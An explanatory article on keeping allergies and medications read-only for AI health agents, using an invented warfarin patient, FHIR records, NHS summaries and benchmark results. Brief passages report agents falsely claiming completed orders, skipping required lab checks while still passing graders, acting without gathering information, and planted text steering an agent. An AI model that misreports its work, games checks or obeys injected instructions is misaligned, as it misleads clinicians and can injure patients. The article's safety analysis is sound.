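# Read-only safety-critical records and editable operational state in AI health agents

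## What do AI health agents store, and what does "read-only" mean?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. In health care, agents summarize patients' charts, book appointments, send reminders and fill in insurers' forms. Errors in some of the data they handle are much more harmful than errors in the rest. A wrong appointment time means a wasted trip for the patient, whereas a wrong allergy entry or dose can injure her.

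One design for health agents builds on that difference. The agent may read whatever its task requires, including safety-critical facts. It may change operational state, meaning routine items such as appointments, reminders and task lists, on its own. It may not change a protected record, which is a stored health fact such as an allergy or a current medication. It can only propose a change, which has no effect until a person with the authority to decide reviews and accepts it.

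Maria, an invented patient, has a severe penicillin allergy and takes 5 mg of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, every day. Her data also include an 8:00 reminder to take the tablet, a clinic appointment and a delivery address for her medicines. Under this design, her agent may move the appointment or the reminder. It may read the allergy and the dose freely, but any change to either must go through a person. Whether an item is read-only depends mainly on how much harm a wrong value could do, and some items are harder to classify than these.

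### Reading and writing through tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are software functions that each have a name and a few inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured message with the function's name and input values. Software outside the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model bases its next output on that result.

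A read call, such as a request for Maria's medication list, returns a copy of the data without changing the original. A write call creates, alters or deletes something, and the next person who opens the schedule or chart will see the change. The two calls look similar in the model's output, since each is a line or two of text, but the outside software runs a different function for each. An organization can therefore give an agent the read function and withhold the write function.

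Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task, stops or hands the task to a person. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, an assistant that only generates text might draft a message about scheduling. An agent could find the eligible patient, check the required information, contact her, offer the free slots, book one and trigger the preparation instructions, with nobody involved unless the agent flags a problem. They conclude that health care now has to govern the steps an agent takes as well as the answer it gives, and they list the systems an agent can write to among the things to control.

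Many agents never write to a chart. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has any one of four properties: execution in several steps or a loop, calls to external tools, memory that lasts across steps, or coordination among several roles. One system in the survey, EHRFlow, breaks a physician's complex request into smaller analyses of a patient database, which requires reading and computing but no changes to patient records. Whoever sets up a system decides what it may write, and calling it an agent doesn't settle that.

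### The chart, its copies and its format

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its patients' charts, which include diagnoses, medications, allergies, test results and visit notes. Epic, an American company, sells one of the most widely used. Facts from a chart are usually copied elsewhere. Maria's warfarin dose, for example, may be in the clinic's EHR, the pharmacy's software and an app on her phone. The system of record is the store whose value counts as authoritative when copies disagree. For a dose that her clinic prescribes, this would normally be the clinic's EHR. The authoritative value can still be wrong. If a nurse typed the wrong dose into the EHR, every copy taken from it repeats the mistake.

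Health software exchanges these facts in a common standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced "fire"). FHIR divides a chart into typed records, each with its own set of fields. An Appointment record holds a time and the people who are to attend. A MedicationRequest holds a prescriber's order, so Maria's would carry the drug, the dose of 5 mg and the frequency. Her allergy belongs in an AllergyIntolerance record, and in simplified form its main fields could look like this:

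| Field | Maria's value | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|
| patient | Maria | Whose record it is |
| code | Penicillin | The substance |
| clinicalStatus | active | Whether the allergy is current; the other values are inactive and resolved |
| verificationStatus | confirmed | How certain the allergy is; other values include unconfirmed, refuted and entered-in-error |
| criticality | high | How dangerous a future exposure could be |
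| reaction | anaphylaxis, severe | What happened on a past exposure, and how bad it was |
| recordedDate | 2019-03-12 | When someone first entered the record |
| recorder | clinic physician | Who entered it |
| asserter | Maria | Who supplied the information |

The last three rows carry part of the record's provenance, the stored account of who or what supplied a fact, when, and from which source. The status fields matter because an agent with write access could change Maria's allergy from "active" to "resolved". That one change could be enough to stop her next prescriber's software from warning about penicillin, even with the allergy still in the record.

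### What read-only leaves open

Read-only means that the agent cannot change a record. Other people must still be able to correct it, because a wrong record that nobody could fix would be dangerous. Clinicians adjust warfarin according to regular blood tests, so Maria's order for 5 mg will probably change, perhaps within weeks. Her allergy record could also change if a specialist tested her and found that she tolerates penicillin. Under the FHIR standard, an allergy record can be marked as resolved or refuted, and a clinic can mark a mistaken one as entered in error.

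A read-only record can still be wrong. Suppose Maria tells her agent that her doctor lowered her warfarin dose to 4 mg yesterday, but her chart still lists 5 mg. The chart may be a day out of date, or Maria may have misheard. An agent that assumed the locked value was correct would keep telling her 5 mg. The design calls for the agent to leave the record unchanged, tell her that the two doses disagree, and pass the discrepancy to someone who can resolve it.

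Read-only permission applies only to a particular connection between an agent and a data store. The same agent may have other connections with different permissions.

### Agents in the clinic and agents with a memory of their own

Health agents work in two settings. In the first, clinicians or staff use an agent that their organization has connected to its EHR. The chart is the system of record, and there is usually an obvious reviewer, such as the prescriber or a pharmacist.

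In the second, a patient brings her own data to a personal agent, often a general chatbot. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported in January that consumers could connect medical records and wellness apps such as Apple Health to ChatGPT. *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic’s Claude* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in November the EHR company athenahealth began letting paying Claude users link their official medical records to the chatbot.

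A personal agent may also have agent memory, meaning facts and notes that it keeps between conversations, outside the EHR. If Maria mentions her warfarin in March, the agent can store "takes 5 mg daily" and use it in June. If the clinic lowers the dose in her chart, the agent's note still shows the old dose until it is updated. No clinician vouches for the note either. Banning the agent from writing to the clinic's chart doesn't protect the note, because the agent writes its own memory.

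In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers records that providers and health plans hold, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* points out that the same records largely lose that protection once a patient uploads them to a consumer AI product. Some companies voluntarily promise separate memories and compartmentalized storage for health data. Those promises concern who can see the data, and would not stop an agent from overwriting Maria's recorded allergy with a mistaken one.

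The two settings can overlap, since a product for clinics may also offer memory. ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals and other health organizations, has a feature called improved memory. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, the feature is off by default, and customers should not enter protected health information while using it. A clinic that follows this advice keeps its patients' facts in the chart, where the agent has to look them up each time.

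### What agents can read and write in late 2026

OpenAI announced a connection between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic on September 1, 2026. Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, or whether her medications have changed. According to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT answers with a summary that points to the supporting entries in the chart. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* lists clinical notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results as data the connection reads, but doesn't mention allergies. The list may be incomplete, and the available data vary with each hospital's configuration, so clinicians should check whether an entry like Maria's penicillin allergy reaches the model.

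OpenAI describes ChatGPT's connection to Epic patient charts as "currently read-only" and says it cannot update medical records, place orders or message patients. Each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account, and the connection can open only the charts that account can open. The data travel through interfaces as FHIR records. *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) quotes an Epic post saying that these interfaces are freely available, so other developers could presumably build a similar connection.

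Physicians who evaluated the connection for OpenAI gave 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses and judged 99.1% of responses safe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the lowest score was for reviewing medication history and safety, where 97.9% of 284 tasks were rated safe. About six tasks therefore had an unsafe answer, in the area that the protected records cover. A read-only connection does not prevent these errors, because the agent can still misreport Maria's dose to the clinician who is able to change it.

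Some other parts of the product are not read-only. Hospitals can add plugins from other companies, including Photon, which drafts and sends prescriptions. OpenAI states that a prescriber must review and authorize each prescription, and that Photon does not handle controlled substances. In a workspace with both plugins, a clinician could have ChatGPT read Maria's medications from Epic and draft a new prescription in Photon within one conversation. The Epic connection would not copy that prescription into her chart. Photon's rule is roughly a proposal-and-review process, but it applies to new orders rather than existing records.

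On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released what it calls computer-use agents for health care, which click, type and move between applications as a member of staff would. *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of asking an insurer to authorize an MRI scan, which requires someone to find information in the patient's record and enter it into the insurer's separate website. Such an agent can in principle read anything the screen shows and write anything the logged-in account can enter. Unlike the Epic connection, it has no short list of record types, so its limits have to come from the account's permissions and the controls around the agent. OpenAI says organizations can configure approvals and agent access and keep audit logs.

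*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes tests of the model GPT-6 Astra on simulated EHR inboxes. In one task, the model read notes on a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight, then drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions for the caregiver and a separate chart note. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned until a clinician approved them. Reviewers rated 99% of the model's actions clinically safe across 325 tasks. Even an unsigned note is a kind of write, though it is harmless as long as nobody acts on it before it is signed. The result is encouraging for tasks that end in drafts, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if an agent with a clinician's login misread its instructions and signed the note itself.

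Epic plans more connections with outside software, in both directions. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported in October that Epic's agents, and agents that its customers build, would be able to get information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications. Connections from outside agents into Epic are due in 2027 and will use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI applications to data and tools. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, announced this at a conference in November, but Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that she gave no month and did not specify which clinical or administrative functions the connection would expose. It is therefore still unclear what outside agents will be able to read in Epic and whether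 they will be able to write anything.

Brendan Keeler, who advises on health data exchange, argued in the same session that "MCP is just an API", an ordinary interface between programs, and so has the same limits as the EHR behind it. He added that software working through the screen can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an API allows, which gives developers a reason to use it when the API lacks a function. Seth Howard of Epic replied that direct connections are generally preferable where they exist because they are faster and cheaper to run. If a hospital tries to keep Maria's allergy read-only by withholding a write function from the direct connection, but gives the same agent a clinician's screen, the agent may still be able to change the allergy there.

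## Which health facts should be protected, and which may an agent edit?

An organization can decide which items an agent may edit by applying five tests to each one: how badly a wrong value could hurt the patient, how soon someone would notice, whether anyone could undo the effect, how many later decisions rely on the item, and who has authority over it. These tests work better than dividing items into "clinical" and "administrative", because those categories don't reliably show how much harm an error could do. Maria's delivery address is administrative, but an error in it could leave her without warfarin for a week. A note that she dislikes mushrooms may be in her clinical chart and matter only to the hospital kitchen.

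### Five tests for each item

The most important consideration in deciding whether to protect a health fact is the worst harm that could plausibly follow if it were wrong. A wrong penicillin entry can end in anaphylaxis, a sudden allergic reaction that can kill. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so an error in either direction is dangerous. Most wrong allergy entries hurt nobody, because most patients will not need that particular drug this year, but allergy entries should still be protected for the sake of the patients who do.

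Errors also differ in how long they stay hidden. If an agent books the wrong day, Maria will probably see it in her calendar, or the clinic will call. An allergy missing from her record causes no symptoms, so the error can go unnoticed for years. The first sign of it may be her reaction when a doctor prescribes penicillin.

Staff can restore a database field in seconds, but they sometimes cannot undo the effects of the change, such as Maria swallowing a tablet. A wrong edit can do more harm when more decisions rely on the item. Maria's latest clotting-test result affects her next warfarin dose, the date of her next test and perhaps a surgeon's decision to operate, whereas her reminder time affects one notification.

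The last test is authority, which has drawn most of the recent attention from professional bodies. In October, the American Medical Association released a framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for the result (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). In *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that hospitals write an "authority map" for every agent. The map would name an accountable human owner, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it may take with and without human approval. Hospitals can't map agents they don't know about, and in a September survey he cites, 72% of 250 US healthcare leaders reported AI tools or agents running without formal IT approval.

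Authority does not always belong to a clinician. A prescriber decides Maria's dose, but Maria decides whom the hospital should call in an emergency.

The five tests can conflict, and they should not be added up as scores, because several mild answers could then outweigh a fatal one. It is safer to protect any item where serious injury is possible, whatever the other tests show. For all other items, the remaining tests help decide whether the agent may make the change itself or should first get a quick confirmation from Maria or a member of staff.

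### Six questions about stored information

Computer scientists have a more general way to describe such items. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents whose behavior depends on information kept from earlier interactions. They propose six questions about each stored item. They are mainly interested in what an agent stores for itself, but the questions work equally well for an entry in a chart. Applied to Maria's allergy and her reminder, they give these answers:

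| Question | Penicillin allergy | 8:00 warfarin reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: what permits this item to influence an action? | A clinician's confirmed entry | Maria's request and a current warfarin order |
| Scope: which people, tasks, tools or periods may use it? | Anyone who treats Maria, at any time | Maria's agent, for this drug, while the order is active |
| Mutability: can someone revise, replace or lock it? | Clinicians can revise it; the agent cannot | The agent can move the time within limits |
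| Provenance: which source, date and processing produced it? | Maria reported it and a physician entered it in 2019 | The agent created it from the order and Maria's chosen time |
| Recoverability: can someone reverse it and the decisions it caused? | The entry, yes; a dose of penicillin, no | The time, yes; a late tablet rarely matters |
| Actionability: is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that software will carry out? | Evidence, which prescribing software turns into a warning | A commitment that runs by itself every morning |

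Several of the questions come with a rule. For authority, Ding and colleagues hold that a record may influence an action only while its permission is still in force. Suppose Maria's doctor stops the warfarin. Nobody has edited the reminder and its time is still correct, but the order it was based on has ended, so the agent should stop sending the reminder. For scope, a change may narrow an item's permitted uses but may never silently widen them. For recoverability, every action should keep a link to the records that justified it. If the clinic discovered that "5 mg" was a typing error, those links would show which reminders and refill requests relied on it.

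The six questions help determine how to manage an item, but they cannot replace the harm test because none of them measures injury. On actionability, for example, Ding and colleagues argue that an item needs stronger safeguards the more directly it leads to action. The reminder runs without anyone looking at it, while the allergy entry does nothing until a person or program consults it. By that measure, the reminder would need tighter control, even though the allergy entry is far more dangerous for Maria.

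Authority is also the least studied question. Only 72 of the 435 works address it, compared with 160 for mutability. Ding and colleagues consider whether this is because many agents serve a single trusted user and store things nobody minds losing, so detailed permissions would add overhead without reducing risk. They accept this explanation for disposable information but reject it for information that an agent keeps and acts on in ways that matter. An allergy clearly belongs to the second group.

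### Short lists that health services already use

Health services have had to decide which few facts a clinician needs about a patient she has never met. A list of protected records could start with those facts.

The International Patient Summary is a standard format for a brief record that can follow a patient across borders. The *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* from HL7, which maintains FHIR, describes 16 sections, ranging from current problems and immunizations to advance directives. It requires only the sections on allergies, medications and problems (the conditions that clinicians are currently monitoring). If a required section has no entries, the document must give a reason, such as "not asked". This keeps readers from mistaking a blank allergy section for a statement that the patient has no allergies. An earlier version of the guide also recommended sections on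 past procedures, medical devices and immunizations.

The summary is a snapshot of a chart, so corrections belong in the chart, under whatever editing rules the clinic has. The guide requires each summary to name its author, which is a person if someone compiled it by hand and a device or system if software assembled it. When a person checks a software-assembled summary, the software remains the author and the summary also names that person.

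Scotland's Emergency Care Summary is closer to the design for AI agents, because it gives human professionals read-only access to someone else's record. It holds a copy of data from the patient's general practitioner (GP), and changes come from the GP's system. According to NHS Scotland's *Emergency Care Summary (ECS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), the summary contains the patient's identity and contact details, current repeat medicines, short-term medicines from the last 30 days, allergies and adverse reactions that the GP has recorded, and any palliative care data. Patients can agree to a fuller summary with significant diseases and care plans, but only about 3% had one in 2020. Staff in emergency departments and out-of-hours services can read the copy but cannot alter it, and GPs can check who has looked at it.

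*The Scottish Emergency Care Summary*, an evaluation by SCIMP, a Scottish group on information in general practice, describes a case that shows the value of the allergy list. A 20-year-old man with tonsillitis told a clinician that he was allergic to penicillin but not to erythromycin, a common substitute. His summary listed an erythromycin allergy. After a long discussion, he remembered that he had once taken erythromycin and collapsed.

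The same evaluation shows how a read-only copy can mislead. SCIMP surveyed emergency and out-of-hours staff in January 2010. In a second phase it collected 120 forms from staff at NHS 24, Scotland's telephone advice service. On 43 of the forms (36%), staff noted that the medication list did not exactly match the patient's own account. Some lists still contained drugs that a hospital had stopped, and others lacked drugs from psychiatric clinics. The sample was small and staff chose whether to reply, so 36% is a poor estimate of how many lists were wrong, but the problem was common enough for busy staff to mention it. Users see a warning to verify everything with the patient.

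England's Summary Care Record works similarly. NHS England's *Summary care records* (2023) lists its core contents as identity details, allergies and adverse reactions, current repeat medicines, repeat medicines that ended in the past six months, and short-term medicines from the past twelve months. Additional information can include major diagnoses, immunizations, carers' details, treatment preferences and end-of-life wishes. According to NHS Digital's *Summary Care Records (SCR)*, long-term conditions, significant medical history and communication needs now appear by default unless the patient has declined to share them.

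NHS England calls the GP record the "source record", and relevant changes to it update the summary that professionals elsewhere view. A medicine that a dentist or hospital prescribes appears in the summary only after it is added to the GP record. England, like Scotland, therefore has many readers and one main place where changes are made.

Medications and allergies are in the core of all three summaries, so they are the clearest candidates for protection. Support for protecting diagnoses is slightly weaker, since the British systems treat them as additional information. These core lists are best treated as a minimum, because their designers were choosing what an emergency clinician should read, not considering what an agent could damage by writing to the record. Body weight, for example, is in none of the three cores, although a wrong weight can produce a wrong dose.

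### Maria's data, item by item

The table below applies the five tests to twelve of Maria's items. Its entries are judgments, and a clinic could reasonably place some of them differently.

| Item | What a wrong value could do | May the agent change it alone? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Cause a fatal reaction | No | Her doctor or an allergy specialist |
| Warfarin order, 5 mg daily | Cause bleeding or a clot | No | The prescriber |
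| Latest clotting-test result | Lead to a wrong warfarin dose | No | The laboratory |
| Body weight | Distort doses that depend on weight | It may add a labeled home reading but not replace the clinic's value | Clinic staff |
| Pregnancy status | Expose a fetus to a harmful drug, or stop a drug Maria needs | No | Maria and her clinician |
| Resuscitation wishes | Lead staff to withhold or force treatment | No | Maria and her clinician |
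| Emergency contact | Leave the hospital unable to reach her family | Only after Maria confirms | Maria |
| Reminder frequency | Lead her to take a double dose | No, it follows the order | The prescriber |
| Reminder time | Delay a tablet | Yes, within a set window | Maria |
| Clinic appointment | Waste a trip or delay a blood test | Yes, within a set window | Maria and the clinic |
| Delivery address | Send her medicines to the wrong house | Only after Maria confirms | Maria |
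| Dislike of mushrooms | Spoil a meal | Yes | Maria |

The two reminder rows belong to the same reminder. Moving it from 8:00 to 9:00 changes when Maria takes her 5 mg. Changing it from once to twice daily could lead her to take 10 mg a day, even though the order in her chart still calls for 5. Software that protected only the medication order would allow this. The agent should be able to edit the time but not the drug, amount or frequency, which are copied from the order. For some patients, changes to the time also need a limit. An hour makes little difference with warfarin, but people with Parkinson's disease may need levodopa at precise times, so a pharmacist could set the permitted window for each drug.

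Appointments need a similar limit. Tsipursky calls the boundary between administrative and clinical action "porous" and gives scheduling as one example. If Maria's appointment is for the blood test that guides her warfarin dose, moving it by a day is routine, but the agent should ask the clinic before moving it by two months, because that would leave her taking a risky drug without a check.

A food dislike and a food allergy can sound identical. If Maria says "I can't eat shellfish", she may be describing a taste, a religious rule or a reaction that once sent her to a hospital. The agent should ask which she means. If she mentions swelling or trouble breathing, it should propose an allergy record and avoid shellfish in the meantime. Moving an entry from her allergies to her dislikes also changes a protected record, because it removes the warning. Clinics may well want different rules for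 adding a warning and removing one.

Body weight is hard to classify. It changes often and is frequently measured on a bathroom scale, so locking it completely would leave the chart out of date. But doctors calculate some doses from it, including those of enoxaparin, an injected drug against clots that is often given at 1 mg per kilogram. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg, or about 154 pounds. If an agent stored 154 in a field meant for kilograms, the calculated dose would be 154 mg instead of 70 mg. The agent can safely add a home reading with its date, unit and source, but it should not replace the weight used to calculate doses until a staff member has checked the new one.

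An error in Maria's pregnancy status is serious in either direction, because warfarin can harm a fetus, but stopping it without a substitute could leave her with a dangerous clot. She will usually know she is pregnant before her clinic does, so her statement carries a lot of weight, but a clinician still has to decide what it means for her drugs. With her permission, the agent should tell her clinic quickly, without changing her chart or warfarin order. Privacy also matters. For example, NHS England leaves fertility treatment and pregnancy terminations out of the Summary Care Record unless the patient asks to include them.

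An error in the emergency contact is hard to detect, since nobody may discover a wrong number until Maria is unconscious. But doctors have no special knowledge of whom she wants the hospital to call, so sending the change to a physician would add work without making the record safer. It makes sense for the agent to read the new name and number back to her and save them once she agrees.

Resuscitation wishes need the strictest handling of anything in the table. A mistaken entry could lead staff to let Maria die, or to restart her heart against her will, and neither can be undone. The decision is Maria's, but many places also require a clinician's signature before staff will follow it. The International Patient Summary allows for this by linking its description of a patient's directives to the supporting documents and consents. An agent can help staff find the signed document. If Maria says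 in conversation that she has changed her mind, the agent should alert her clinician promptly and leave the document unchanged.

### Sorting by whether an action can be undone

A rival approach classifies what an agent does rather than the data it touches. In *Healthcare AI Governance*, Hughes (2026) argues that the rules hospitals have refined over decades about who may see which data cannot capture the risk from software that acts. He proposes assessing what an agent could break by asking whether its action was reversible, whether it touched a live system of record, and how far the effects spread before a person saw them. He points to a company whose software reads charts, assigns billing codes and creates claims with no manual retyping, so an error goes straight into a transaction.

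His criticism applies most directly to rules that rank data by how private they are. Private data aren't necessarily dangerous, since a note about Maria's divorce may be very private without affecting any treatment. The five tests start from injury, so part of his objection doesn't apply to them. But they still classify mainly items rather than actions, and an agent can do both harmless and harmful things to the same item.

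It is hard to judge which actions are reversible. Clinics can correct a chart entry and often keep its history, so AI Health Pulse's *When the Software Stops Asking*, a newsletter article, overstates the software's limits when it treats a change to the clinical record as final, unlike booking a follow-up visit. tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026), a blog post for developers, argues that reversibility depends on the system that receives the action. A deleted row can be recovered if someone built a way to recover it, but a sent email can't be unsent. Developers would have to specify which actions can be undone even for a more capable model.

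Sorting by type of data and sorting by reversibility give different answers for Maria's penicillin allergy. Suppose an agent changes the allergy's status from "active" to "resolved" at 9:00. A rule based only on whether the record can be restored would allow the edit, because the EHR keeps the old value and staff could restore it with a click. A rule based on the type of data would forbid it. If a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, at 9:20 and Maria takes it at 10:00, restoring the entry at noon does not help her. Hughes would probably object to the edit as well, because it changes a system of record and its effects can spread quickly. But his approach requires someone to predict that spread for each action, while protecting all allergy entries does not.

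In other cases his approach gives the better answer. Suppose Maria has waited six months to see a heart specialist, and her agent cancels the visit because it clashes with a dentist's appointment. Appointments are operational state, so a rule based only on the type of data would allow the cancellation. But the clinic may give the slot to another patient within minutes, and Maria could wait another six months.

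*Authorization boundaries*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, sorts an agent's actions by both consequence and reversibility. The agent can read and make easily reversible local changes automatically. It notifies people about reversible changes to shared material. For consequential actions that reach the outside world, such as sending an email, a person must approve the exact action. Destructive actions need approval from two people or an emergency override.

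For Maria, the type of data could set the minimum level of control, and the type of action could only make that control stricter. The agent could only propose changes to her recorded allergy or dose, even if they were easy to reverse. The agent could move a routine appointment to another free slot and notify her, but it would have to ask before giving up the specialist visit. Deleting an allergy record outright might need a second reviewer.

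Such a rule also has to cover repeated small changes. An agent could postpone Maria's blood test by three days, which is within its limit, and then do so three more times as her calendar changes. Each delay is minor and reversible, but together they add up to twelve days. The software should therefore measure the limit from the clinic's original date and count changes made by any other agent with access to her calendar.

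## Why should an agent not change allergies or medications silently?

An agent makes a silent change when it alters a record without asking or telling anyone responsible for that record. A silent change to an allergy or a dose is dangerous even if the agent is usually right, because the people who could correct a mistake have no reason to look for one. The error stays in the record until somebody finds it by chance or a patient gets hurt.

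### From one changed field to an injury

Suppose Maria's clinic gives its agent write access to her chart, which lists an active penicillin allergy. Before a routine visit, the agent messages her to check her details, and she replies that she hasn't had any trouble with penicillin for years. She means that she hasn't taken it, but the agent concludes that the allergy is gone and changes its status to "inactive".

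Four months later, Maria has a chest infection and sees a doctor who has never met her. He orders amoxicillin. The prescribing software compares the order with her current medications and active allergies, finds no conflict and shows no alert. The pharmacy's software runs a similar check, but it copied its allergy list from the clinic, so it finds nothing either. Maria takes the first capsule at home.

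All the software in this story works as its developers intended. The order passes a doctor, a pharmacist and two automatic checks, but all four rely on the same field, so they aren't independent safeguards. The doctor or pharmacist could still find out about her allergy by asking her directly or by seeing it in a separate list of inactive allergies, which some EHRs may show. But patients forget, as the Scottish man with tonsillitis had forgotten his reaction to erythromycin.

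Unlike with a wrong appointment, nothing happens to reveal a missing allergy warning. Most prescriptions raise no alert, so the doctor's screen looks the same for Maria as for a patient with no allergies. He would notice the missing alert only if he already knew about her allergy.

An agent that adds a false allergy makes a more visible mistake, because the entry appears on the list and triggers warnings that someone may question. The false entry can still harm a patient by keeping her from a drug she needs.

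Either error can spread as the record is copied. By the time someone corrects Maria's chart, the wrong status may have reached the pharmacy, a hospital, a referral letter and the app on her phone. Correcting the chart doesn't change the letter. Other agents that work from the same data can also act on the mistake. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a governance guide for academic medical centers, describes a chain in which one agent's recommendation goes to a scheduling agent and then to an agent that requests insurance approval. Each agent treats what it receives as authoritative, so one early error can reach several systems before a person reviews the result.

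### How an agent comes to write a wrong value

In Maria's case, the agent stored an inference as a fact. AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a draft clinical note, make the same kind of mistake. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found a note that listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had only offered a choice between them. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done that day, although the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

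Agents also mishear or misread. In the same audit, a scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The names sound alike and both products are common, so a reader could easily accept the wrong one. Another scribe recorded half the paracetamol dose the clinician had specified.

An agent's copy of a record can become outdated while the agent is working. Suppose an agent copies Maria's medication list at 9:30, her doctor lowers the warfarin from 5 mg to 4 mg at 10:00, and the agent saves its updated list at 10:15. If the software replaces the whole list, the agent unintentionally restores the 5 mg dose. The agent's own notes create a similar risk. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary from months ago can override newer evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher.

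An agent may also open the wrong chart. If it confuses Maria with another patient of the same name and moves her allergy to the other patient's chart, that patient gets an unnecessary warning and Maria loses the warning she needs.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) lists eight types of error that an agent can make in an EHR, including actions on the wrong patient. Others include doses ten times too high or too low, a correct number with the wrong unit, a valid code for the wrong drug or test, and an order that ignores a laboratory result. Another is false completion, in which the agent reports an order that it never placed. If Maria's agent told her it had recorded a new allergy but had not, she might stop mentioning the allergy to her doctors. Ghafouri inserted these errors into correct runs to test whether other models would catch them, so the list doesn't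 show how often agents make them.

Sometimes a request lacks information that the agent needs. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to update a patient's chart because she needs a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The request is legitimate but doesn't state the dose, so the agent should look it up or ask. The example is one of 144 tasks with simulated tools. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

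Further training made four such models much more cautious but also less helpful. Plaut notes that the simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options, without acting, usually did well on both counts. None of the training runs led the models to adopt it consistently. The tested models were fairly small or freely downloadable, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

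Finally, someone other than the user can plant text in a message or document that makes an agent store a false fact or follow an instruction the user never gave.

### How often agents err when they write to records

The best-known test of agents in an EHR is *MedAgentBench* (2025). It has 300 physician-written tasks in ten categories, and a simulated EHR with about 100 de-identified patients and 785,000 FHIR records. The agent has up to eight rounds per task, and in each round it can read data, submit a write or finish. It gets only one attempt at each task, because a single wrong action can have serious consequences in health care.

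Five of the ten families can require a write. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the agent records a measurement in one family and places a referral or similar request in another. In the other three, it must check a laboratory value or its date before deciding whether to order something. The test software never carries out the writes. It checks that it can parse each request, reports to the agent that the write succeeded, and grades the request afterwards.

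Scores have risen quickly. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that the first models passed between 4.0% and 69.67% of the tasks. GPT-4.1 then reached 91% on a second version of the benchmark, which improved the agent's instructions and tools, and 98% with a memory of earlier work. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) reports 94.0% for its own medical model and 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The medical model was built from a general model whose main weakness was writing to the chart. The general model often identified the right clinical action but then submitted a record with a missing field or a wrong code, which the server rejected. A rejected write is fairly safe because it leaves the chart unchanged, but a wrong write that the server accepts is much more dangerous.

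These overall scores mix reading with writing. They also include tasks on which the right response is to do nothing. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, ran a dummy agent that finished immediately without opening a record, and it passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the first two versions. They built a third version with 508 tasks, of which only 45 reward inaction, and reported the two groups separately:

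| Model | MedAgentBench, all tasks | Version 3, agent must do something | Version 3, agent should do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cura 1T | 94.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 77.3% | 93.3% |

The first column comes from Chen and colleagues and the other two from Mantravadi and colleagues. GPT-5.5 failed nearly a quarter of the tasks that required it to act, and three of the 45 tasks where it should have left the record unchanged.

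These results don't show that GPT-5.5 corrupts a quarter of the charts it touches, because not every failure involves a wrong edit. Six of the 20 task types in version 3 are lookups, such as finding a patient's age, and they must count among the tasks that require action because a dummy agent can't pass them. Some failures are also technical, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored zero on two task types that require an exact clinical code the task doesn't supply. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. Still, version 3 is more useful than the overall scores above 90%, because it shows that these two models were better at holding back than at acting correctly.

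An agent can pass the benchmark without working safely. Ghafouri removed the laboratory check that should come before the order from 38 correct runs, and the benchmark's own grader still accepted all 38 because the final order was unchanged. In real use, an agent that skips the check will sometimes place an order that the laboratory result would have ruled out.

One correct run is also weak evidence that the next will be correct. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small models the same 50 tasks five times each, with identical inputs, using a low and a higher setting for randomness. At the higher setting, the larger model placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and on all 43 its orders differed from run to run. On 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. The drug differed on five tasks and the dose on three. The smaller model's orders never differed in clinical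 content, though some went to the wrong address on the server. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model might show none of these problems.

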